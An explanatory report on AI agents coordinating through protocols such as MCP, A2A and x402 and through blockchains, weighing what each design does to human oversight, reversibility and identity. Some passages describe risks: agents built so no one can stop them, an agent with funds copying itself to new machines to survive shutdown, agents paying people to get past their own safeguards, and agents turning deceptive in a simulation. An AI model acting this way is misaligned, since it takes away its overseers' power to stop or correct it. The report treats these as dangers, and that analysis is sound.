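# AI agents coordinating over decentralised networks: design choices, risks and oversight

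## How agents coordinate through shared protocols and blockchains

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that plans and acts with tools to reach a goal. Its tools may be scripts, other companies' online services or a web browser. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator runs it day to day and can change or halt it. The operator may be the principal, a software supplier or a hosting company.

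Agents from different developers increasingly use shared protocols to find one another, hand over work and pay for it. These protocols are public rules for the format and order of messages, so developers no longer have to write custom code for each new pair of agents. Some projects also put part of this coordination on blockchains so that no single company runs it. Anyone designing or evaluating such a network needs to know how it affects oversight, meaning people's ability to identify, check, limit, monitor and stop an agent, and to hold someone responsible for it.

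Even a small purchase between two agents involves other parties. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists the principal, the agent, the provider of the model or tools, the operator of the wallet that holds the money, and the counterparty. Gong holds that the legal principal remains a human being or an institution, however much of the work software does. But in a chain of delegation, a firm instructs an agent, the agent relies on someone else's model and perhaps on a second agent, and each of those depends on software that a third party controls. Gong therefore argues for checking whether every step with economic consequences stayed within the principal's mandate, not just whether the first instruction was legitimate.

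### Blockchain terms

A public blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep. Anyone can read and use it, and it is very hard to alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the university-based Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), compares it to a bulletin board where people can post but nobody can remove anything. The computers run a consensus procedure to agree on the order of the posts, so every reader sees the same final record and nobody can spend the same coin twice. A valid transaction eventually gets onto the board even if some of the computers' owners want to keep it off.

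Data on a public blockchain is visible to everyone by default, so confidential material needs extra protection. Every computer that validates transactions also repeats every calculation, so users pay a fee for each one and heavy computation has to happen elsewhere. Running a language model takes a great deal of computation, so an agent "on the blockchain" nearly always runs on an ordinary server and sends transactions to a blockchain.

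A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it and can hold and send money. For instance, it might hold a buyer's deposit and pay it to the seller once both have signed.

A wallet is the set of cryptographic keys that control an account on a blockchain, and whoever can sign with them controls the money. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts this with the access keys of ordinary web services, which grant a limited permission that the service can withdraw. A signing key is more like cash, because anyone who holds it has authority over the money. A transaction is permanent once final, so a mistaken transfer can't be undone, whereas a failed request to a weather service does little harm. Alqithami's survey of 317 works covers agents ranging from those that only read blockchain data to those that sign transactions by themselves,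 and this warning applies fully only to agents that can sign.

A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Companies issue most stablecoins. Allen and colleagues point out that the two best-known issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. So an agent that pays in stablecoins still depends on a company that can freeze its money, even if the network has no central operator.

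Two further tools can help strangers' agents trust each other. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement that a particular program is running inside. Manufacturers designed enclaves to resist attacks by software, and the versions now common in servers trade some protection against people with physical access to the machine for speed. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. An agent could use one to show that it is on a list of approved suppliers without revealing which one it is.

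Sybil identities are many false identities that one party controls to gain undue influence in a system. Blockchains protect their own consensus procedure against them by giving participants weight according to their computing power or money at risk, not the number of identities they hold. This does not protect the applications built on the blockchain. A rating system for agents that counts every account equally is as open to fake reviewers on a blockchain as anywhere else.

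### Five layers

The system has five layers: access to tools, messages between agents, identity and reputation, payment, and the computers that everything runs on.

The usual standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its database or calendar sets up an MCP server. An agent can request a list of the server's functions and then call them, whichever language model the agent uses. The newsletter AI Central's *Protocols in Production* put the number of published servers above 10,000 in February 2026 and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the adopters.

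MCP has no provision for one agent giving work to another. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for that purpose in April 2025, and IBM folded a competing protocol into it that August. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects:

- An Agent Card is a small machine-readable file with the agent's name, its skills, the address at which to reach it and the way to log in. It normally sits at a fixed location on the owner's website, so that any other agent knows where to look.
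- A task is the unit of work. It has an identifier and moves through named states: submitted, working, on hold for more input or for authorisation, and at the end completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
- A message carries text, data or a link.
- An artifact is what the task produced.

Under A2A, the client sees the remote agent's card, a task identifier and a series of task states, but nothing about the agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Companies like this because they can offer an agent without exposing how it works, and competitors seem unlikely to cooperate on other terms. However, it seriously restricts oversight, whether or not the agents use a blockchain. A principal can log everything its own agent sends and receives, but once that agent delegates a task, the log shows only that the task was "working" and then "completed" on another party's system.

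The Agent Card also calls for some caution, because its contents are claims that the agent's owner makes about the agent, as Allen and colleagues observe. Owners can sign their cards, an option that AI Central traces to version 0.3 of the protocol, from July 2025. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists signed cards among the features of version 1.0, stable since March 2026, and presents them as cryptographic verification of identity. A valid signature ties a card to the holder of a particular key and shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but it is not evidence that the agent can do what the card claims. Many cards also don't follow the protocol's format. In July, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) described what the directory APIs.io found when it searched for cards. By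 September, the directory's own page, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, listed 421 providers with a card and graded 258 as conformant, so most passed but nearly four in ten still failed.

Identity and reputation form the third layer. A company can keep a directory of agents it has vetted, or an agent registry can list them publicly, with an identifier, a description and sometimes a record of past work for each agent. The registry can be stored on a blockchain, as it is under the ERC-8004 standard on Ethereum. In the payment layer, agents can pay by card or bank transfer through a company's programming interface, or in stablecoins through x402, a protocol in which a server quotes a price and the agent pays it immediately. Gong states explicitly that agents can do business with one another without putting every payment on a blockchain.

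It is uncertain how much agents use the blockchain versions. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, whose current version has data up to September 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 530,266 ERC-8004 registrations across 16 blockchains and 432,913 x402 payments on one of them, Base. The two figures are not strictly comparable because agents may also have paid on other chains. Still, having more registered agents than recorded payments suggests a thin market, and Shen and colleagues describe the volume of business as limited.

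The last layer is the hardware, and the choice here matters most when somebody needs to switch an agent off. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all built A2A into their cloud platforms. An agent there is a program on a rented server, and it often calls a language model on another company's servers. Some developers put agents inside secure enclaves. Some networks rent out computing power from many independent owners in return for tokens.

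### Who governs the protocols

The Agentic AI Foundation now includes both MCP and A2A in its *Projects* list. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, announced the new body in December 2025 with founding contributions from Anthropic, the payments company Block and OpenAI, including MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and Ghumare dates its move into the new foundation to 17 August 2026. x402 has a separate foundation, which has also been under the Linux Foundation since April 2026. ERC-8004 is an Ethereum community standard and belongs to none of these bodies.

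In its own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the A2A Protocol project promises "neutral governance" and protection from the constraints of a single vendor, though governance by several vendors might be a more exact description. In February, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chair of its governing board. Its new members that month included JPMorgan Chase, American Express, Huawei and the stablecoin issuer Circle. The foundation had 146 members then and 305 by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge*.

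The foundation controls the specifications and the shared code, regardless of who sits on its board. It can change the format of an Agent Card in the next version, but it cannot halt agents that use the current one and has no complete list of them.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose an importer's purchasing agent needs a product leaflet in Portuguese and has no regular translator. It searches an agent registry on a blockchain and finds a translation agent with some favourable feedback. The registry entry gives a web address, from which the purchasing agent fetches the translation agent's Agent Card. The card lists the languages on offer and how to make contact.

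The two agents then exchange A2A messages and settle on $0.50. The protocol specifies the format of these messages but leaves the negotiation to the two language models. When the purchasing agent places its order, the translation agent's server replies with the price in machine-readable form, as x402 prescribes. The purchasing agent's wallet signs a stablecoin transfer, the blockchain records it, and the agent resends its order. Allen and colleagues recall that the web's designers reserved an error code, 402, for small payments like this one, but the idea failed because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can apply a spending rule instead of making each decision afresh.

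The translation agent then translates the text, and may use MCP to look up the importer's product names in a terminology database. The task's state changes from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", and the agent returns the Portuguese text as an artifact. Finally, the purchasing agent posts a rating to the registry.

| Step | Does it touch a blockchain? | Who could block or undo it? |
|---|---|---|
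| Search the registry | Yes, but only to read | Nobody can erase the entries; a search website can hide them |
| Fetch the Agent Card | No | The translation agent's operator, who can take the file down |
| Agree on $0.50 | No | Either agent's operator |
| Pay | Yes, with a stablecoin transfer | Nobody can reverse a final transfer; the issuer can freeze the tokens |
| Translate and deliver | No | The translation agent's operator, its hosting company or its model provider |
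| Leave feedback | Yes, with a new entry | Nobody can delete the entry from the record |

The translation itself never touches a blockchain, and nobody has checked it. The seller's own server reports the job as "completed", and by then the importer's money has moved. One remedy is escrow. On the marketplace SingularityNET, as Allen and colleagues describe it, a smart contract holds the buyer's payment and releases it on delivery, while the computation runs on the seller's own servers. Escrow protects the buyer if the seller disappears, but it offers much less protection against a bad translation, because the contract can't test the quality of the Portuguese.

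The same job could run without a blockchain. The importer would use a company's directory and pay through that company's account system, and the A2A and MCP steps would stay the same. If something went wrong, the company could refund the fifty cents and remove a fraudulent translator from the directory. However, its control over the directory and payments would also let it remove an honest translator or raise its commission.

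### Three things people call decentralised

A system is decentralised when many independent parties run it under common rules, so that none of them can change or halt it alone. Writers on AI agents use the word for at least three different situations.

Allen and colleagues note that agent ecosystems are already decentralised in one sense, because the agents come from different companies, use different language models and pursue different objectives, with no natural point of control over them all. But they also note that this is very different from a blockchain. The computers that maintain a blockchain compete under fixed rules, so a breach is well defined and can be penalised. Agents share no such rules. Any guardrails come from the individual developer or the model provider, and two agents in the same transaction may have quite different ones.

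Agents can also coordinate through infrastructure without a central operator, such as a public blockchain. Allen and colleagues define decentralisation as the absence of meaningful control by one entity or a small group of entities. They focus on two kinds of control: the power to exclude someone's transactions and the power to decide how the system changes. Members often make decisions about changes by voting, with votes weighted by the number of tokens each member owns. According to the survey, many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only.

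The remaining case is the unstoppable agent, which its maker has set up so that no single party, including the maker, can shut it down. Allen and colleagues list such agents among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised technology.

Any of these three situations can easily occur without the others. A thousand agents from a thousand developers may all run in one company's cloud, and that company could switch them off in an afternoon. A2A's announcement uses the phrase "peer-to-peer collaboration", which accurately describes the messages but not who owns the servers. An agent that pays for everything over a public blockchain may run on a single machine that its owner can unplug, though the payments already made would stand. A lone developer could also try to build an unstoppable agent without any wider market of agents around it. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone could stop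 a "decentralised" network of agents unless they know which of the three situations the word refers to.

### Autonomy of intelligence and autonomy of execution

The word "autonomous" has caused similar confusion. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that an agent with a wallet is autonomous because it can earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues discuss this claim in a chapter on misconceptions.

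According to the survey, AI researchers and blockchain developers use the word "autonomous" for different properties. To an AI researcher, an autonomous system acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of following a fixed program, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. To a blockchain developer, an autonomous smart contract is one that outsiders cannot tamper with, censor or shut down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. An ordinary smart contract has a good deal of execution autonomy but no intelligence autonomy, since it does exactly what its code prescribes. A present-day AI agent is close to the reverse, since it chooses its own steps, often with some skill, but an administrator can turn off the server it runs on.

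A wallet does not make the language model more capable or the server harder to shut down. In the survey's terms, it gives the agent automation, because the agent can trade and pay without a person approving each transaction. Banks and card companies can provide the same automation through their own programming interfaces, which agents have already used. Several of the survey's authors work at blockchain companies, but this conclusion weakens a popular sales argument, so it at least does not serve their employers.

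Part of the claim still holds after Allen and colleagues' criticism. A payment system on a public blockchain can be hard to censor, and it processes an agent's transaction in the same way as one that a person signs. The payment system offers these advantages to any user, but they are weaker when the money is a stablecoin that the issuer can freeze. Automation also matters for oversight, because it removes the approval step at which a person could have refused the transaction.

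An agent with funds might rent a new machine whenever someone shut down its old one. Its resistance to shutdown would come from its ability to copy its program and keys to the new machine and restart there, while the wallet would only pay the bill. An agent that calls a commercial language model over the internet also depends on the model's provider, which can cut off its access however much money it holds.

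## Deciding whether to decentralise, and which parts

People who want agents to coordinate without a central operator usually give four reasons: agents owned by strangers need a neutral place to interact, a platform with one owner is a single point of failure and of control, fixed rules let agents make promises they cannot break, and spreading control guards against concentrated power. Any of these reasons can be right even if the others are wrong, and a designer might accept one for payments but reject it for the computers that run the agents.

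### Neutral ground for strangers' agents

Agents from different companies have no widely accepted way to show each other whom they represent, what they may do and how they will pay. In *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, Catalini, Crowley and colleagues argue for using blockchains to fill this gap. The article appeared in the newsletter of a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, so it gives an investor's view. They want each agent to carry signed credentials that link it to its principal, permissions and record. They argue that a public blockchain would be a neutral place to look these up because none of the parties would own it. They expect merchants to keep blocking agents until a common standard exists.

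Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, sees a similar role for that blockchain. ForkLog reported that the uses he listed in a February 2026 post were bots hiring other bots, security deposits and, eventually, settling disputes on the blockchain. *Vitalik on Ethereum's Role in the AI Agent Era* (2026), WuBlockchain Podcast's summary of his May interview, describes Ethereum as a shared layer for data, computation and economic coordination, and adds that it will need stronger privacy for agents to use it at scale.

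Minghui Xu, a computer scientist at Shandong University, takes the argument furthest in *The Agent Economy* (2026). Xu points out that banks and card networks ask for identity papers or a company registration, which software does not have. Anyone can generate a pair of cryptographic keys and start using a blockchain immediately. Card processors charge around 30 cents plus a percentage for each payment, which rules out purchases worth a tenth of a cent.

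However, a company's agent already has someone with identity papers behind it. The company can open an account, set a limit and let the agent spend. Company-run services can also handle tiny sums. Catalini and colleagues report that a marketplace from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo processed more than 34,000 transactions in its first week, with fees as low as $0.003. Stablecoins were among its default payment methods, so the example supports using stablecoins for payment, but it doesn't show that the marketplace itself needs to be ownerless. Only an agent with no principal needs Xu's route, and it is very hard to hold anyone responsible for such an agent.

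The case for decentralising is stronger for small sellers. A payment processor takes on some of a merchant's risk, and Catalini and colleagues explain that a server with a price list but no website or registered company is hard to assess. On an open network, the server's developer can start charging without a merchant agreement, but buyers then carry the risk that a processor would have refused to take on.

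The law can also require a privately owned platform to be neutral. Allen and colleagues compare blockchains to the rules that make the owners of communications lines lease them to competing internet providers on equal terms. Under these rules, a company can own the line but can't favour its own service. A regulator could impose a similar duty on a dominant agent marketplace.

### Single points of failure and control

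Cloud outages in 2025 provide some direct evidence for this reason. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Wu (2026) records that an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 took down the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood within minutes. Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum stopped during any cloud outage that year, although Allen and colleagues note that some other blockchains have had repeated outages. But Ethereum's reliability was little help to Coinbase's customers while Coinbase was down. An agent marketplace that kept its records on Ethereum but ran its agents in Amazon's cloud would have the same weakness.

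Dependence on a model provider is harder to remove. Catalini and colleagues concede that "whoever controls the model ultimately controls the outcome," though this weakens their own case. They imagine a community whose members vote on policy while AI agents allocate its money. The model's provider could change the agents' behaviour with an update, whatever the members had decided. They call for cryptographic guarantees about how a model was trained, which instructions govern an agent and whether the provider can alter it after deployment. A blockchain can store these guarantees, but they have to be produced by other means.

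There are also fewer independent models than agents. Gong cites a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. Models from different companies also tend to fail in similar ways, according to Allen and colleagues. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on another, so one attack could affect many unrelated agents.

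Some developers hope to end this dependence with networks of independently owned computers. Wu reports that more than 70 operators jointly trained Covenant-72B, a language model that matched commercially deployed open-weight models (those anyone can download) on standard benchmarks. Other figures are less encouraging. The computing network io.net lists 327,000 devices, but that total includes old registrations and fake devices from 2024, and only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Chutes, a service on the Bittensor network, pays out 20 to 40 times more in token rewards than it earns from customers.

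Supporters also claim that such networks are cheaper. Renting a processor from one can cost much less than renting it from a cloud company, but Allen and colleagues find no systematic comparison of what a finished job costs. Slow connections between scattered machines can cancel the saving, especially in training very large models. Allen and colleagues expect smaller jobs, such as running an existing model, to be cheaper. Even for these jobs, prices that depend on token subsidies may not last.

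### Promises that nobody can break

Suppose a company runs a marketplace and promises to keep its commission at 2%. Sellers know that it could raise the rate once they depend on it, so the promise may not persuade them to join. Allen and colleagues describe research on how a company could solve this problem by giving up control. In their example, a platform gives its users verifiable control over how many advertisements it shows. The platform loses some freedom, but its promise becomes believable, and it might earn more as a result.

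They also borrow the phrase "monopoly without a monopolist" to describe a public blockchain. Everyone has a reason to use the same record because everyone else does. This would normally give the record's owner great power over prices and access, but a public blockchain has no owner who could exploit its users.

When people make promises in business, they leave much unsaid and rely on custom, reputation and the courts to fill the gaps. Allen and colleagues doubt that agents will follow all the same unwritten rules, so they see value in exact rules that agents can take literally. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to perform a computation, and the payment stays in escrow until the contract has checked a cryptographic proof that the second agent did the work, so neither has to trust the other.

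A contract can't check a translation in this way, and Gong observes that it also can't detect whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent before it signed. Someone has to judge such cases. An AI model could do so quickly, but The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Synergies Between AI and Blockchains* reports that Buterin called AI judges "the most risky" way to combine AI and blockchains.

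Fixed rules also remove the operator who could suspend a fraudulent agent or refund its victims. Allen and colleagues point out that bad ratings are a poor substitute because they arrive after the harm. But a company can make a believable promise while keeping some of its power. For example, it could fix its commission in a smart contract and keep the right to suspend fraudsters.

Agreements between decentralised projects can also break down in ways their rules don't cover. Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol completed a $7.5 billion merger in mid-2024, but by October 2025 Ocean had pulled out in a dispute over roughly $84 million in tokens. Wu notes that, unlike in a conventional company merger, there was no established legal framework for resolving the dispute.

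### Protection against concentrated power

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel runs SingularityNET. In *Dr Ben Goertzel*, an opinion article for the newspaper City AM, he says he wants to connect AI agents in a network that nobody owns. He thinks democratic control by a great many people offers the best chance that AI with general, human-like abilities will develop in cooperation with humanity. In the later *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he argues that, given the geopolitical situation, an open network is probably safer than trying to confine the technology to a large company or a government laboratory.

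People outside the blockchain industry make similar arguments. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recommended putting AI "in everybody's hands" to provide checks and balances. But wide access to a company's models does not give users control over the company. Similarly, anyone may be free to join an agent network even though a few people set its rules.

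In *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, Buterin mentions the idea that decentralised cryptocurrency can balance centralised AI as one of several connections that are easy to make at a superficial level. For the idea to have substance, a network would have to spread control over something that matters. Allen and colleagues found that many blockchain marketplaces for data and AI models use blockchains for payment, but several keep the payment rules under central control. Grass, for instance, collects web data through people's spare internet bandwidth and pays them on a fixed scale.

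Goertzel also acknowledges that people can fork an open network by copying its software and running it separately. The owners of a fork could remove any safeguard they disliked, and the original community would have no authority over them. Goertzel proposes a cryptographic method to make forking harder.

Open access would not make the participants equal either. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People who could afford the best agents might therefore gain an advantage even in a market with no owner, and that advantage would grow faster if agents negotiated thousands of times a day.

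### Two complete proposals

Xu's *The Agent Economy*, from February 2026, proposes using a blockchain for nearly everything an agent does. Computer owners would register their machines on it, and agents would bid for computing time with funds from their own wallets. Each agent would create its own identity, build up a reputation score on the blockchain and pledge that score as collateral. Smart contracts would hold payments, restrict agents to approved sources of knowledge and enforce spending rules. Agents would also vote on prices and on changes to the system. The language models and their computations would remain off the blockchain, and secure enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs would provide evidence of what ran.

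Xu wants agents to stop depending on human intermediaries, so that they can pay for their own computing and electricity out of what they earn, but also proposes many human controls. Rules could let an agent buy computing power but not human labour, since an agent with money might pay people to do things that its own safeguards stop it from doing. Large payments would need several independent approvals, auditors would certify agents before they could enter some markets, and "designated safety entities" could halt dangerous agents. Legal responsibility would start with the human sponsor and gradually shift towards insurance and the agents' own deposits.

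These controls conflict with open entry, which Xu gives as a main reason for using a blockchain. A halted agent, or whoever runs it, could generate new keys and return under another identity. Certificates would prevent that only in markets that turn away uncertified agents, and somebody would have to decide which auditors count. The safety entities would need power over wallets or contracts, so they would be partly running the system themselves. Xu offers no prototype or experiment to show how these controls could work alongside open entry.

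Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper from March that has not been through peer review, starts with a different problem. In most systems of several agents, the same agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result. Ruan calls this a "Logic Monopoly" and would divide the work among three branches, as a constitution divides the powers of a state:

- Legislation sets the task's limits in smart contracts.
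- Execution takes place inside secure enclaves.
- Adjudication checks the output before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and passes disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs through smart contracts.

The blockchain would permanently record agents' identities, their contracts and the outcomes of disputes. Agents that broke the rules would lose their stake and their ability to receive small payments. Ruan describes four scales of use: a private system within one company, joint ventures, supply chains and a public network. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on NetX's blockchain and token.

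According to Ruan, this structure makes safety a property of the whole system, so careful agents no longer lose business to faster and cheaper careless ones. Ruan cites good evidence of a problem. In one benchmark, combined attacks on agents succeeded 84.3% of the time, and in a simulated economy 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises without being explicitly rewarded for it. But these figures come from studies of other systems and don't measure how well Ruan's structure works. Ruan illustrates the structure with a worked example of cross-border financial settlement.

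The most useful idea in the proposal is a check before each irreversible step, because decentralising removes the operator who could reverse mistakes afterwards. A company could do this without a blockchain by giving separate teams the power to set limits and approve results. The blockchain would matter if outsiders feared that managers might overrule those teams. Separating the roles doesn't guarantee independent judgement, because if the agent that does the work and the agent that checks it use similar models, the same malicious prompt could mislead both.

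### Markets partly sealed off from the human economy

Xu would make agents the economic peers of people. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider keeping the agent economy partly separate from the human one. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade. Such an economy may be designed, or it may grow as more people use agents. It is permeable to the extent that it and the ordinary economy can affect each other. They expect the present course to produce a large, highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned.

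Their main concern is speed. Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one, so any limits have to be in place beforehand. They compare the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs apparently triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar collapse in a permeable agent economy could spread to people's savings and jobs.

One form of insulation would be a separate currency for agents. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One gives way and receives compensation in the agents' currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user. Limiting the currency's exchange for ordinary money, possibly under human supervision, would reduce losses outside the agents' market if the currency collapsed. They don't propose cutting the market off completely,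 because it would be useless if agents couldn't deal with people and ordinary businesses.

Dollar stablecoins, which agents overwhelmingly use for x402 payments, don't provide this insulation, because they are designed to be worth the same inside and outside the agents' market. A separate currency would be hard to contain on a public blockchain, where anyone could open an exchange between it and a stablecoin. Its smart contract could restrict transfers to approved accounts, but someone would have to approve them, so partial sealing fits a company or a consortium better than a network without an operator. Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is. A firm that kept its agents inside a sealed market might lose business to one that didn't, so a barrier would probably need agreement among many firms or a rule from a regulator.

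### A procedure for each layer

Gong claims less for blockchains than Xu or Ruan does. In Gong's view they don't make agents trustworthy, but they can reduce friction between parties who don't know each other or trust each other only partly. It follows that a designer should decide separately about each layer of a network, and can do so with three questions:

1. Who must trust whom? If everyone already accepts a particular company or public body, it can run the layer, and a blockchain would add cost without solving a problem. Shared control becomes worthwhile when the participants are strangers or competitors and some of them would gain from altering the records.
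2. What must be reversible? The designer should list the likely errors, such as a stolen key, a false rating or a payment to the wrong seller. Anything that someone may need to undo should stay off the blockchain, or wait in escrow until the time for complaints is over.
3. Who must be able to halt it, and how quickly? The answer has to be a person or organisation with a name, and the design has to give them that power. If there is nobody to name, the layer should carry only losses that its users can afford.

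Tools rarely need decentralising, because each tool has an owner who can refuse access. Messages need a common format, which A2A already provides without a blockchain. Messages may contain confidential material, so each party should keep its own log.

Identity and reputation are the best candidates for shared control. Competing companies want a record that none of them can secretly edit, and sellers with good ratings want to be able to take them to other marketplaces. But people must be able to remove libel and personal details. A designer could put identifiers and digital fingerprints of the ratings on a blockchain, and keep the text on ordinary servers, where it can be deleted.

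Whether to decentralise payments depends on the amount and on how well the parties know each other. A buyer may accept an irreversible transfer of fifty cents to a stranger, but would want escrow or a bank for $50,000. An identified operator should be able to switch off each agent, which is a reason not to run agents on anonymous owners' computers, especially while the cost advantage is unproven.

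### One marketplace in three designs

Suppose importers' agents hire translation agents through a marketplace, at $0.50 a leaflet. One company could run it with a private database and its own payment accounts. Alternatively, seven trade associations could form a consortium with a shared ledger that only members can write to. Any member could suspend a translation agent for 48 hours, but a longer suspension, a refund or a rule change would need five votes. Central banks and commercial banks are exploring a similar shared platform for much larger sums in Project Agorá, which Gong describes. A third option is to use smart contracts on a public blockchain to list the agents and transfer stablecoins, with no administrator.

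| | Company-run | Consortium-run | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see orders and payments? | The company sees all of them; users see their own | All seven members, unless they encrypt some records | Anyone can see payments and ratings; the texts stay with buyer and seller |
| Who can stop one agent from trading? | The company | Any member for 48 hours; five members for longer | Nobody in the marketplace; search websites can hide the agent |
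| Who can stop the whole market? | The company | Five members | Nobody, unless the contract includes a pause |
| Who can undo a payment? | The company, with a refund | Five members, with a correcting entry | Nobody, once the transfer is final |
| Who can change the commission? | The company | Five members | Nobody, if the contract fixes it permanently |

In every design, the translation agent's own operator can still switch it off, and its model provider can still cut it off.

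Suppose a thief steals a popular translator's signing key late on a Saturday. The thief accepts 4,000 orders, returns nonsense and collects $2,000. In the company-run market, an employee on call can suspend the account that night and refund the importers on Monday. If the employee has misread the evidence, an honest translator loses a weekend's business and can appeal only to the company.

The consortium can act just as fast, because a single member can impose a suspension. Refunds take longer because five members have to agree, but this requirement also prevents any single member from using refunds to favour its friends. The members could still act together to keep new competitors out, so they would need published admission rules and an outside body to hear appeals.

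On the public blockchain, the importers' agents have to notice the bad translations and stop buying, and by then the money is gone. The designers could make the contract hold each payment for 24 hours to give buyers time to complain, but honest translators would wait a day for each fifty-cent payment, and someone would have to judge the complaints. The designers could also give a committee the power to pause the marketplace in an emergency, but it would then work much like the consortium.

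The company-run design is the sensible starting point for this marketplace because most users are registered businesses, they may want to keep product texts and order volumes private, and mistakes need quick correction. The company could fix its commission in a smart contract and let translators take signed copies of their ratings elsewhere, which would remove much of its power to exploit them. A consortium would be better if the importers were competitors who refused to let one company see all their orders. The public design would make sense if translators had good reason to fear exclusion by any company or consortium, and if buyers could afford to lose the price of every order.

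## Identifying agents and judging their record

A marketplace can suspend a fraudulent translation agent only if it can tell that agent from the others. If the operator can return an hour later under a new name, the suspension achieves very little. Similarly, a good record helps buyers only if it belongs to the agent they are about to hire.

*Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, was joining a project to build a durable identity layer for agents, so that websites could find out who is behind them. Several competing schemes already exist, and they give overseers quite different information.

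### What an identity must connect

Gong argues that a name or a wallet address is not enough. Suppose an importer complains that a translation agent leaked a confidential leaflet. An investigator would need the agent's identity to lead to five things:

- A responsible person or firm, who can answer the complaint and pay for any harm.
- The model and software version. An operator can replace the model overnight and keep the agent's name, and the old ratings then describe a different system.
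- The wallet, so that the investigator can trace payments and check that the agent that took the money also did the work.
- The permitted tasks, which help to distinguish a mistake from something that nobody authorised.
- The agent's history, including complaints, suspensions and changes of owner.

An agent has to be linked to both its record and a responsible person, and those two have to be linked to each other. A long history attached to an anonymous wallet might help a buyer, but it gives an investigator no one to contact.

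### Certificates, identifiers, accounts and registries

A web certificate confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain such as example.com. The authority that issues it sometimes checks the company's registration too, but most certificates only show control of the domain. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft specification that extends this system to agents. The specification links an agent's name to a domain, a certificate and a public log of registrations. The sample name on the Agent Name Service website includes a version number, which is useful but can't prove which model is running.

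A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder creates and controls without asking a registrar. It leads to a document containing the holder's public keys and the addresses of its services. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such identifiers give no information about how an agent has behaved. Other parties can add signed credentials, such as one from a chamber of commerce confirming that a registered translation firm holds a particular identifier.

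Companies also issue their own identities, usually as accounts on their platforms. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* describes a service from the company Fingerprint that lets websites recognise authorised agents from OpenAI, Amazon's AgentCore and other suppliers. Fingerprint claims "100 percent certainty", which is a marketing figure. Recognising an agent's supplier also doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent.

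The main blockchain registry for agents is ERC-8004. The table compares it with the other schemes.

| What the identity leads to | Web certificate | Decentralised identifier | Company-issued account | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or firm | The domain's holder, sometimes with a checked company name | Only if a trusted party adds a credential | The customer, as far as the company has checked | A wallet address; a name only if the owner gives one |
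| Model and software version | Normally absent; Agent Name Service adds a version number | Optional | The company can record it if it hosts the agent | Optional |
| Wallet | Absent | Optional | The customer's payment account | Included |
| Permitted tasks | Absent | Only through a credential | The company can set and enforce them | The owner's own description |
| History | Registrations, but not conduct | Absent | The company's private records | Public feedback |

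Company accounts are the best of these schemes for oversight, because the company has at least collected a customer's payment details and can act on a complaint. However, the record belongs to the platform, so an agent that leaves has to start again. A designer can combine the schemes. For example, an ERC-8004 entry may list a decentralised identifier among the agent's addresses, and that identifier may carry a credential from a body that has checked the firm. ERC-8004 does not require this, so a marketplace would have to make it a condition of entry.

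### How ERC-8004 works

People from the Ethereum Foundation, the wallet maker MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It consists of three smart contracts, and each blockchain that adopts it is meant to have one copy of each.

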